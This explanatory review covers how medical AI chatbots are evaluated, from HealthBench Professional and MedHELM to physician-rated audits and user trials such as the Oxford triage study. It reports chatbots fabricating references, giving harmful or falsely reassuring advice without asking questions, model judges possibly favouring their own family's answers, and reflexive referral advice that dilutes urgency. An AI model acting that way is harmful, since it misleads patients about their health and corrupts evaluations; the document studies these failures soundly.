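| Communicating with patients | 69.1 |
| Medical understanding | 60.5 |
| Evidence-based medicine | 58.7 |
| Clinical decision-making | 55.5 |
| Safety and ethics | 48.8 |
| Medical calculation | 47.0 |

All ten models did best at patient communication, although the set has few such tasks. Scores for safety and ethics had the widest range, from 21.0 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 62.5 for GPT-6 Astra. All ten also scored lower on planning and carrying out treatment than on assessment and diagnosis. The kind of criterion they failed most often was gathering and clarifying information, such as the heart failure patient's three pillows. The median pass rate for these criteria was 66.1%.

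### MedHELM

MedHELM, a Stanford-led project that Bedi and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, began with a list of the jobs that medical staff do, whereas HealthBench began with conversations. McKinney and colleagues describe a clinician-checked taxonomy of 121 tasks in five areas: clinical decisions, notes, communication with patients, research and administration. MedHELM matches existing and new datasets to these areas. It combines closed-ended tests, which a program can score, with open-ended tasks that a panel of language models marks. In Fierce Healthcare, Nigam Shah of Stanford called the two projects "highly complementary", because HealthBench concentrates on situations outside health systems.

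Bedi and colleagues' May 2025 preprint covered nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini. On a scale from 0 to 1, most scored between 0.73 and 0.85 for writing notes and between 0.78 and 0.83 for communicating with patients. Scores were lower for research assistance (0.65 to 0.75), support for clinical decisions (0.56 to 0.72) and administration (0.53 to 0.63).

These ranges fit the later HealthBench Professional results, where models also scored higher on communication than on decisions. But some of the gap between areas may come from the marking, because a panel's rating of a well-written note and the share of correct choices on a billing task are different quantities, even on the same scale. McKinney and colleagues add that overall scores hide variation between tasks, and that the separate tasks may not resemble a whole clinical workflow. A model could do well on separate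 tests of summarising a record and choosing a drug, then choose badly when it has to rely on its own summary.

### How reliable is a model judge?

OpenAI tested its judge on fixed answers that physicians had also marked. The test set has 60,896 examples, and OpenAI scored the judge by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". If physicians had marked 80% of criteria as met, a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 80% of the time but have a macro F1 of only 0.44.

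The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another. In the MedHELM preprint, the panel also agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another, with an intraclass correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.43 between clinicians, where 1 is perfect agreement. The panel scored only slightly higher than the automatic metric BERTScore, which reached 0.44, while ROUGE-L reached 0.36.

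Matching a typical clinician is a modest achievement when clinicians agree this little. The kind of disagreement matters too. A judge's random errors largely cancel out over thousands of criteria, so the average score is still sound. But if a judge is consistently slightly too lenient on vague answers, a larger test won't correct the error. Two judges can therefore agree with physicians equally often and still produce different benchmark scores.

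**Changing the judge.** Inspect Evals reran HealthBench with GPT-4o mini, a cheaper judge, and compared the results with OpenAI's:

| Model | OpenAI's published score | Score with GPT-4o mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35 | 39 |
| o1 | 42 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52 | 47 |
| o3 | 60 | 51 |

The models ranked in the same order, but the gap between first and last shrank from 44 points to 29. Every rerun except GPT-3.5 Turbo's used a sample of 250 conversations, with a standard error of about two points, and the Gemini model was a later version. Sampling error could explain the small differences but is unlikely to explain o3's nine-point drop. On the Consensus criteria, three models had error rates of 19% to 22% in the rerun, compared with 8% to 12% in OpenAI's paper. A published HealthBench score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing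 which judge was used.

McKinney and colleagues advise using a judge from a different model family, because models can strongly prefer output from their own. The standard judge for HealthBench Professional is OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which marks OpenAI's other models as well as their competitors. *InclusionMed* used the same judge, so its runs independently check the answers but not the marking.

Results from Cruz and Rey-Blanco are consistent with such a preference. Their company, TietAI, built a medical system on Google's Gemini models and had both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mark its answers. Across successive versions of the system, Gemini's scores were three to ten points higher than GPT-5.4's. But Gemini may mark all answers more leniently, whichever model wrote them. Testing this would require both judges to mark answers from both model families. If Gemini scored Gemini answers eight points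 higher than GPT-5.4 did, but GPT answers only three points higher, the five-point difference would suggest favouritism.

**Length.** Judges may prefer long answers even when the extra text adds nothing, and long answers also have more chances to meet a criterion. These effects are hard to separate. When TietAI shortened its system's answers from an average of 4,383 characters to 2,789, the GPT-5.4 score rose from 61.7 to 62.7. For answers of exactly those average lengths, the length penalty would have fallen by 4.7 points, but the score rose by only 1.1 (before rounding), so the shorter answers probably lost more than three points' worth of criteria. Gemini's score fell from 67.7 to 65.9 according to the main results table, but a footnote reverses the two numbers.

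The shorter version scored better or worse depending on the judge. Neither score shows whether a doctor with little time between patients would have preferred it.

How a tester feeds in the conversation can affect the score nearly as much as the choice of judge. In HealthBench Professional, 115 tasks include a follow-up message, such as a request to turn the previous answer into a table. Cruz and Rey-Blanco found that a common testing script sent the system only the last message. When they supplied the whole conversation, their system's score with GPT-5.4 as the judge rose from 52.2 to 58.5.

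McKinney and colleagues recommend using the same judge throughout a study, having people re-mark a sample of its verdicts, and comparing the judge's agreement with people to the agreement between human markers. For a hospital, the most useful sample would probably over-represent the negative criteria, because dangerous statements may be too rare to affect overall agreement.

### Who writes the test

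OpenAI published HealthBench Professional alongside the product that scored highest on it, as the Becker's article *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reported. A company in this position chooses the tasks, the criteria, the length penalty and the judge, and those choices can favour its own models even if it doesn't intend to cheat.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians who have reviewed over 700,000 example responses. OpenAI uses their feedback both to guide how ChatGPT answers health questions and to set evaluation criteria. This could favor OpenAI's models, because a model developed around one group's idea of a good answer has an advantage when similar doctors write the rubric, even if it was never trained on the test. OpenAI has also asked a separate panel of physicians to compare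 model and physician answers. This avoids using a model as the judge, but OpenAI still controls the comparison.

A model that ranks first on HealthBench Professional won't necessarily rank first at other clinical work. With GPT-5.4 marking, GPT-6 Astra ranked first among the ten best models in *InclusionMed* on both diagnosis and treatment tasks in HealthBench Professional. But on PhysicianBench, a test from outside OpenAI in which models work inside a simulated health record, it completed 46% of cases, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 completed 62%. This change in ranking doesn't prove bias, because PhysicianBench also requires a model to find information and place orders correctly.

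In OpenAI's defense, it made the conversations, criteria and code public. In Fierce Healthcare, Justin Norden, head of the health AI company Qualified Health, praised the first HealthBench because others could verify the results. Such openness is uncommon. *InclusionMed* found that only 104 of 388 candidate benchmarks supplied enough material for anyone to reproduce them directly. Openness also made possible the reruns with other judges and allowed a small company, TietAI, to report a score of 62.7 on a test where OpenAI's own product scored 59.0. That lead is too small to be conclusive, because TietAI's score alone has a standard error of about 2.3 points.

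TietAI scored version after version on the same 525 public tasks and used the failures to decide what to change, so some of its improvement may not carry over to new questions. Public questions can also end up in a model's training data. Private test sets reduce both risks, but outsiders have to trust whoever holds them.

Outsiders who can see the criteria can also check the medicine in them, but a criterion can match expert opinion and still be wrong. Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue in *Position* that medical AI research often treats human opinion as the truth even when better evidence exists, which makes it hard to recognise a model that outperforms the experts. Rubrics and guidelines both record what experts believe about a treatment. Kaul and Khurshid say developers should also train and test models on what happened to patients who received it.

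## How good are chatbot answers to health questions when doctors judge them?

In most studies of chatbots' health advice, doctors rate the answers but no patient acts on them. The ratings measure how good the advice would be if someone followed it exactly, and only trials with members of the public can show what people do with it.

### The first comparisons with physicians

In the 2023 study that introduced Med-PaLM, Google's researchers had clinicians rate answers to 140 consumer health questions, written by the model and by other clinicians. The raters judged 92.6% of Med-PaLM's answers and 92.9% of the clinicians' answers consistent with the scientific consensus, and thought about 6% of each set could lead to harm. But they found incorrect or inappropriate content in 18.7% of Med-PaLM's answers, compared with 1.4% of the clinicians'.

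Ayers and colleagues (2023) tested a general chatbot, ChatGPT, in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*. In December 2022, they gave it 195 questions that physicians had already answered on a Reddit forum. Clinicians then compared the two replies to each question without knowing who had written which. According to the review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, the clinicians preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of evaluations. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

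The physicians were volunteers writing to strangers, and their replies averaged 52 words, while ChatGPT's averaged 211. Raters may simply have rewarded the apparent effort. Neither the physicians nor ChatGPT had the patient's record, which a family doctor would normally use. Each exchange ended after one reply, so the study could not compare their follow-up questions, and nobody tracked what happened to the patients afterward. The raters scored overall quality and empathy but did not separately count false statements.

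Later comparisons suggest that the result depends on the question and the judge. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* used health professionals' questions about difficult drug treatments, and the share of answers with factual errors was three to eight times higher for ChatGPT than for physicians. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, which covered inflammatory bowel disease, physicians rated the doctors' answers more accurate, while patients rated ChatGPT's slightly more accurate. Both groups found ChatGPT's answers more complete, and patients may have mistaken completeness for accuracy.

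In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a patient panel rated chatbot and physician replies to people with cancer. The panel trusted the chatbot about as much as the physicians on general education, but less on medical decisions. For medical decisions, 49% of the ratings of the chatbot's replies were slightly trustworthy or worse, compared with 7% for the physicians' replies.

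### Three audits and their error rates

In 2026, news reports said that about a fifth of the answers from five popular chatbots were "highly problematic". The figure comes from *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (Tiller and colleagues, BMJ Open, 2026). In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in the subject rated each answer. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, an answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay person to ineffective treatment, or to harm if followed without professional guidance. The experts rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

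Tiller and colleagues made their questions deliberately hard by choosing subjects prone to misinformation and wording the prompts to push the chatbots towards it. *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (Eickhoff, 2026) gives one example: "Which alternative clinics can successfully treat cancer?" The question presupposes that such clinics exist, so a good answer has to reject the premise. Eickhoff, a professor of medical data science, concedes that neutral questions would probably have produced fewer errors, but argues that the conditions resemble real use because most people don't word their questions carefully. This argument is only partly convincing, because a careless question is a different test from a deliberately misleading one, and the audit included no neutral questions for comparison.

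The published accounts also disagree about Grok. BMJ Group says 58% of Grok's answers were highly problematic, whereas Eickhoff says 58% were problematic to any degree. Eickhoff's reading fits the other results better. The experts rated 49 answers highly problematic in total. If 58% of Grok's answers, or 29, were among them, the other four chatbots would account for only 20 combined, yet the audit found no significant overall difference in quality between the five.

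A separate news story in June 2026 reported that chatbots were right about 76% of the time. The story was probably based on *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), which Penn State announced in *Calling Doctor GPT* ahead of a conference that month. In a week-long competition in autumn 2024, 34 students and staff at the university submitted 212 chatbot answers to real or imagined health problems. They chose between GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the small Llama 3 8B, and two-thirds of the answers came from Gemini. Nine physicians rated the answers from 0 to 5, with one physician rating each answer.

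Mingole and colleagues counted an answer as accurate if its validity score was at least 3 ("average"), and 76.2% of answers met that standard. Using a similar cut-off, they classed 67.3% as not harmful. At least about 9% of the answers must therefore have been both "accurate" and harmful. The competition also offered $1,000 for the entry with the highest harm ratings, which gave participants a reason to look for dangerous answers. Penn State describes the error rate of over 20% as roughly double that of human physicians, but the study did not measure that difference because no physicians answered the same questions.

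In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) typed 222 requests for advice into four public chatbots between September and December 2024. The requests came from common search queries, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" Fifteen physicians rated the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had produced them, though only one physician saw each answer. An answer counted as problematic if it fell below what a board-certified physician in the relevant specialty would write, and unsafe if acting on any part of it could harm the patient.

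By this standard, 21.6% of answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet were problematic, compared with 27.5% from Gemini 1.5 Flash, 31.5% from GPT-4o and 43.2% from Llama (almost all from version 3.1). The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5.0% for Claude to 13.5% for GPT-4o. Doctors who rate answers this way can catch faults that nobody foresaw, whereas Draelos and colleagues point out that HealthBench penalises a dangerous statement only if a physician has listed it beforehand.

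| | Tiller and colleagues | Mingole and colleagues | Draelos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50, worded to invite misinformation | Competition entries, real or imagined | 222 common search queries |
| Answers tested | 250, February 2025 | 212, autumn 2024 | 888, late 2024 |
| Experts per answer | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Main fault counted | Could lead to ineffective treatment or harm | Validity below "average" | Below a specialist's written answer |
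| Share with that fault | 49.6% | 23.8% | 31.0% |
| Share with a more serious fault | 19.6% highly problematic | 32.7% scored 3 or more for harm | 5.0% to 13.5% unsafe, by chatbot |

All three audits included OpenAI's chatbot. About 15% of GPT-4o's answers fell short in the competition and 32% on the search queries, while 52% of ChatGPT's answers were problematic in the misinformation test. The competition had only 26 GPT-4o answers, and the version behind ChatGPT may have changed by February 2025. Even so, a threefold difference within a few months is probably due more to the questions and the pass mark than to the model. None of these figures is a general error rate for chatbots, and none can be compared with a doctor's error rate, because no doctor answered the questions.

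The small studies of newer models, from 2026, mostly show fewer errors. On *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), a test of conversations about stroke care, GPT-5 gave two answers with hallucinations and one with a critical mistake in October 2025. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5 gave none with either. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested four chatbots on the same 11 questions about a wrist injury. Four of Copilot's answers and four of Gemini 3.5 Flash's contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, but none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity did, and no answer was potentially harmful. However, finding no errors in 11 answers is compatible with a true error rate as high as 24%.

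Chatbots still give some potentially harmful advice on other subjects. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a 2026 study of 290 answers about vegetarian and vegan diets, found some potentially harmful content from all five chatbots tested. The researchers warn that a question about diet can become one about clinical safety, for instance when a vulnerable person needs a supplement.

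### Blinded ratings in psychiatry

In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions*, Hish, Nagendran and Compton (2026) compared answers about the antidepressant escitalopram from ChatGPT and MIND, their own system, which retrieves passages from patient leaflets and other medical sources before answering. Both systems had instructions to use fewer than 100 words. Ten psychiatrists rated the answers, generated in mid-2025, without knowing which system had written each.

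| Psychiatrists' verdict | ChatGPT | MIND |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 78.9% | 71.6% |
| Complete | 56.3% | 70.3% |
| Safe | 83.4% | 83.9% |
| Preferred | 57.6% | 42.4% |

The psychiatrists preferred ChatGPT's answers, which were shorter and less complete than MIND's, averaging 45 words against 84. This is the reverse of the pattern in Ayers. The preference came mainly from the four psychiatrists who had qualified most recently, and agreement among all ten was very low, at 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect. MIND scored much higher than ChatGPT for accuracy on an automated rubric, 3.97 to 2.97 out of 5, whereas the psychiatrists rated ChatGPT slightly higher.

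The researchers dropped 12 of the original 50 questions from the comparison because MIND found no answer to them. These generally included questions about drug interactions, so the psychiatrists never rated ChatGPT's answers to some of the questions where a mistake might matter most.

The raters knew that every answer came from a language model, and the study included no human-written answers, so it cannot show whether either system matched a psychiatrist. Hish and colleagues cite recent work in which physicians who did not know the source showed no significant preference between human and model answers. Results can differ when people know the source. In *Patients prefer human psychiatrists over chatbots* (Arbanas, Periša and colleagues, 2025), 89 psychiatric patients put their own questions to psychiatrists, pharmacists and two chatbots in October 2023. The patients were most satisfied with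 the psychiatrists, but they knew who was answering and may have valued the contact as much as the information.

Psychiatrists judged that the escitalopram questions needed a conversation with the patient's doctor 84.5% of the time. Neither system's referrals corresponded to the psychiatrists' judgement of which questions needed one. Recent models also differ in how often they refer people to a professional. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health advice to clinicians, caregivers and patients, Claude Fable 5 recommended consulting a professional in 79.4% of its answers, GPT-5.6 Sol in 90.6% and Grok 4.5 in 97.3%. A higher referral rate is not necessarily safer, because when nearly every answer includes the same advice, patients who urgently need a doctor can't tell from it that their case is urgent.

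### What the chatbots did not ask

The most common problem that Draelos and colleagues recorded was a chatbot failing to ask the user for more information. Because the chatbots almost always answered at once, the researchers counted this only when it made the answer problematic. For example, all four chatbots gave problematic answers to "How can I get rid of swollen ankles?", which is close to what the 74-year-old patient with heart failure might type on her Sunday evening. In another answer, Gemini recommended potassium-rich foods for high blood pressure, which could be dangerous for her because she has weak kidneys and takes spironolactone.

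The chatbot also often accepted the patient's own diagnosis. GPT-4o explained how to relieve sciatica in pregnancy without mentioning that the back pain might be premature labour. When asked what to do about a swallowed penny, it did not check whether the object might be a button battery, which would need emergency removal.

The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study* describes a similar result from a 2025 test with 29 written cases, in which models tended to settle on a diagnosis too early. Eickhoff reports that the 21 models failed to list the right possible conditions more than 80% of the time when they had only basic details, but were over 90% accurate once they also had examination findings and test results. No doctor could reliably diagnose a 30-year-old woman from the words "abdominal pain" either, but a doctor would be expected to ask more before naming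 a cause.

Chatbots can give false reassurance by answering too early. GPT-4o's list of heartburn signs implied that certain chest sensations were unlikely to come from the heart, and the physician who rated the answer noted that a reader could miss a heart attack. Llama attributed a sudden change in bowel habits to diet, stress, travel and infection, and left out cancer. These answers may be true for most people who ask, so someone rating accuracy could easily overlook the fault. In a triage study covered in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), ChatGPT recognised textbook emergencies but often misjudged how urgently other patients needed care.

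### References and wording

Tiller and colleagues also asked the chatbots for scientific references, ten at a time. In 25 attempts, no chatbot produced a fully accurate list, and the median completeness score was 40%. Faults ranged from wrong authors and dead links to papers that don't exist. Newer models still have this problem. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that 18.2% to 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated, as were 10.0% to 58.3% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

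Giving a model real sources does not guarantee a better answer. Mingole and colleagues gave their models passages from medical textbooks and guidelines, then asked seven doctors and medical students to compare the new answers with the original ones. For Gemini, the evaluators preferred the original answer in 136 of 140 pairs.

The wording of a question matters too, although the audits measure this poorly. In the BMJ Open study, experts rated 32% of answers to open questions highly problematic, compared with 7% of answers to closed ones. The open questions usually asked for a list, which gives a chatbot several chances to include something bad. The two sets of questions also differed in content, so the gap can't be attributed to wording alone. The competition at Penn State has the same problem. Prompts of 60 to 250 characters had a median validity of 4, compared with 2 for the shortest prompts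 and 3 for longer ones, but people with rare or complicated illnesses may write more.

A fair test changes the wording but keeps the medical facts. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina and colleagues, 2025) did this by adding typos, extra spaces, and hesitant or dramatic phrasing to patients' messages, which made the models more likely to recommend managing the problem at home. False details can also mislead a model. Eickhoff describes a study in which chatbots repeated and elaborated on invented medical terms from the prompt.

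### The bromide case

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt, which is sodium chloride, with sodium bromide that he bought online. After using it for three months, he came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He developed paranoia and hallucinations, and his blood contained about 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range. He recovered after three weeks in hospital.

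His doctors never saw the conversation, so they could not establish what he had asked or whether ChatGPT's answer had included a warning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its reply included bromide. The reply also included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can be a sensible substitute in some chemical uses, such as cleaning, but the suggestion is dangerous if the person asking plans to eat it.

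The case shows that someone can be poisoned after acting on what he understood a chatbot to say, and the doctors' own test makes that account plausible. It cannot show whether he would have avoided bromide without ChatGPT, whether a current model would give the same reply, or how often such harm occurs. Published cases in general are a poor basis for estimating that frequency. Draelos and colleagues suspect that many harms go unreported because nobody searches a sick patient's chat history, but they also cite a man with severe muscle breakdown whose life ChatGPT reportedly saved by sending him to an emergency department.

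## Do people make better health decisions when they ask a chatbot?

A chatbot can only help people who describe their problem well enough to get good advice, and who then recognise that advice and act on it. Researchers at Oxford tested both steps in a trial that randomly assigned people to use either a chatbot or their ordinary sources. The chatbot group chose the right level of care no more often than the other group.

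### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked them to respond as if they were the patient and at home. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in February 2026, but the participants took part between 21 August and 14 October 2024.

Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill quickly. Each scenario described the patient's symptoms, daily life and medical history, and included some irrelevant facts. The doctors revised the texts until they all agreed on which of five dispositions was best: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended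 answers, then listed the conditions that might explain each case. Their combined lists became the reference standard for "relevant conditions".

Participants in three of the groups had to consult a language model at least once per scenario. One group used OpenAI's GPT-4o, one used Meta's Llama 3, and one used Cohere's Command R+, which searched the internet before answering. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses per group.

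Participants chose a level of care and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Across the trial, 43.0% of the choices of care were correct, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. No chatbot group scored above 44.2%, and none differed significantly from the control group. All four groups tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors had.

The chatbot users did worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition. A response counted as correct if it named at least one, and fewer than 34.5% of responses in any chatbot group did. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the chatbot users' responses were correct, about 47% of the control group's were. The control group also named more of the serious conditions that doctors had marked as red flags.

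Even so, the GPT-4o users were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend a language model to friends or family for medical purposes. Satisfaction surveys are therefore weak evidence that a health chatbot helps people make better decisions.

### Where the right answers got lost

The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios and the same questions, with no user in between. Comparing those answers with the conversations and with the users' final responses shows how much information disappeared at each step:

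| Share that included a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

GPT-4o nearly always named a relevant condition when it had the full scenario, but it did so 29 percentage points less often in conversations with users. The share of users who named a relevant condition in their own answers was about 31 points lower still. At most 53% of users who were shown a relevant condition by GPT-4o went on to name one.

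Users had difficulty choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The models were much weaker at choosing the right level of care, even when given the full scenario. GPT-4o was right 64.7% of the time, Command R+ 55.5% and Llama 3 48.8%. GPT-4o and Command R+ did significantly better alone than with users, but Llama 3 did not. Better communication alone would not have made these models safe for judging urgency, because a user who told GPT-4o everything and followed its advice exactly would still have chosen the wrong level of care about one time in three.

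### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's opening message contained only part of the information needed. Seven of those users added symptoms later, either in reply to a question or unprompted, and the other nine never did. One user given the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, though all three could have pointed to gallstones.

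The models also made mistakes. In two cases, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, a model built its reply around a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model told a participant in the UK to call an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The most worrying example involved two people with the brain-bleed scenario, who both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the person sent to emergency care had said the headache came on suddenly, the classic sign of such a bleed, so the model was responding to a real medical difference, although Bean and colleagues present the case as inconsistency between very similar messages. It was still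 wrong to recommend rest to the other user without asking how the headache began, because a stiff neck and sensitivity to light were already reasons for urgent concern.

Users differed in how they treated the chatbot. Several asked narrow questions, such as whether stress might be the cause, which limited how useful the model's answers could be. One explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another withheld a symptom and later used it to test the model's suggestion. Some people managed well, including a user with the kidney-stone scenario who redirected Llama 3 after it misread the symptoms.

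Thirty transcripts out of 1,800 chatbot responses are enough to identify kinds of failure but too few to estimate how common each one is. They suggest that both users and models contributed to the failures.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

A trial with 1,298 people is slow and expensive, so developers would like a cheaper test that predicts the result. Bean and colleagues tried two possible tests, both added after they had registered their plan for the main trial.

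For the first, they took 236 MedQA questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios and compared each model's accuracy on them with its users' accuracy on the matching scenario. The MedQA score was higher in 26 of the 30 comparisons for disposition and in all 30 for relevant conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the MedQA questions while its users scored below 20%.

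The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated, so a developer could not have used the exam results to predict which scenarios users would handle badly. This matters more than the gap between the scores, which is unsurprising because picking one of four answers is easier than advising a stranger. The comparison is rough, since only six questions matched the tinnitus scenario and ten matched the brain bleed. It also mainly compares scenarios rather than models. The trial included only three models, so it could not establish whether a model with a higher exam score generally helps its users more.

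The other candidate was a simulated patient played by GPT-4o, with instructions to use everyday language, keep its messages short and invent no symptoms. It consulted each of the three models ten times per scenario, for 300 conversations in total, and then answered the same two questions as the human participants.

The simulated patients did considerably better than real people, choosing the right disposition 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their results were also far more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right disposition or none did.

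Simulated patients were a poor stand-in for real users. When they scored ten points higher on a scenario, real users' disposition scores should also have been about ten points higher, but they rose only 3.3 points with GPT-4o, 3.1 with Llama 3 and 2.0 with Command R+. For relevant conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated. A newer model playing a more varied set of characters might imitate patients better, but a developer would have to check it against real people before relying on it.

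### Limits of the trial and attempts to repeat it

The participants were not ill. Each was paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and may have taken less care than someone frightened by their own symptoms. They also could not answer questions that the scenario didn't cover. But their task was easier than a patient's in one way, because every important fact was written down in front of them. A real patient may not have noticed the symptom that matters, or may not think of it as a symptom. Because of these differences, real users might do better or worse than the participants.

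The control group could search the web, so the trial compared chatbots with search engines and the NHS website. People without a reliable source in their own language might gain more from a chatbot than the participants did. The comparison has since become harder to repeat, because search engines now often put a model-written summary above their results, which was still uncommon when the trial took place.

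All three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them would also do better. There is some evidence that later products still had difficulty judging urgency. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice to patients, cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suitable for home care. That study used written cases, not human users, so it doesn't measure how people would act on the advice.

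The closest thing to a repeat with newer models is a much larger Chinese trial. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology enrolled 6,360 adults. Each participant read one of 48 vignettes, guessed the cause and the level of care needed, and then answered again after using either a search engine or one of two DeepSeek models, v3 or r1. Comparing the two answers should show whether the tool improved them, which the Oxford design could not do. The team also tested four models alone and 33 experienced physicians on the same cases.

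The Chinese trial ran from April to July 2025, but its registry entry contains no results. Its exclusion rule could also bias the comparison. The researchers excluded people in the search group who finished in under three minutes, but set the limit at six minutes for the DeepSeek group. The limits may differ because using a chatbot takes longer. But if the longer limit removed more careless participants from the DeepSeek group, it would make the chatbot look better than it was.

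A smaller trial planned in Pakistan will test a possible remedy. Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* (2026) describes the trial, for which Lahore University of Management Sciences plans to recruit 220 people from July 2026 and which is due to finish in July 2027. One group will use GPT-4o with its standard interface. The other will use an interface that makes GPT-4o ask about the patient's history before it suggests anything, then set out the possible conditions, how likely each one is and what level of care to seek. This second interface therefore addresses both the missing information and the difficulty of choosing among suggestions. Both groups can also search the web, with AI summaries switched off. Because both groups use GPT-4o, the trial can test the interface but not whether newer models have fixed the problem.

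### People describing their own symptoms

Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, avoided the problem of imaginary illness by studying people with symptoms of their own. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app agreed to discuss their symptoms with an experimental agent built on Google's Gemini. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions:

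- an ordinary chat with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the user led
- an interview with a fixed list of standard medical questions, such as when the problem began and how severe it was
- the same interview, except that the agent could skip irrelevant questions
- an interview in which the agent chose its own questions and updated its list of possible diagnoses after every reply
- an interview in which the agent chose its own questions and gave its list only at the end

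To check the agent's suggestions, the researchers asked participants at the start and again two weeks later what diagnosis, if any, a clinician had given them. A total of 1,228 people reported one. The researchers counted the agent's list as correct if its first five suggestions included the reported diagnosis.

The four interviewing versions were each more accurate than the ordinary chat, by 27.6% on average. Who chose the questions mattered less than whether the agent conducted an interview. The versions with standard medical questions reached 77.5% accuracy and those that let the agent choose reached 72.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

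Physicians examined 517 of the conversations in more detail. Some wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses from the transcripts, and others judged all the lists without knowing who or what had written them. SymptomAI's lists were more likely than the physicians' to contain the reported diagnosis (odds ratio 2.56). But the physicians had only the transcripts and could not question or examine the patients. They did about as well as SymptomAI when they felt confident in their own lists, and worse when they were neutral or unsure.

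The accuracy figures depend on the 9% of participants who reported a diagnosis. This group resembled the other participants in age, gender and weight, but it excludes people whose symptoms disappeared before they saw a doctor. Some participants may also have known their diagnosis before they talked to the agent, which could have affected how they described their symptoms. The result held up fairly well outside the Fitbit app. In a separate sample of 1,509 people from a US survey panel, an automatic rater judged 72.6% of the lists correct, compared with 77.7% for Fitbit users.

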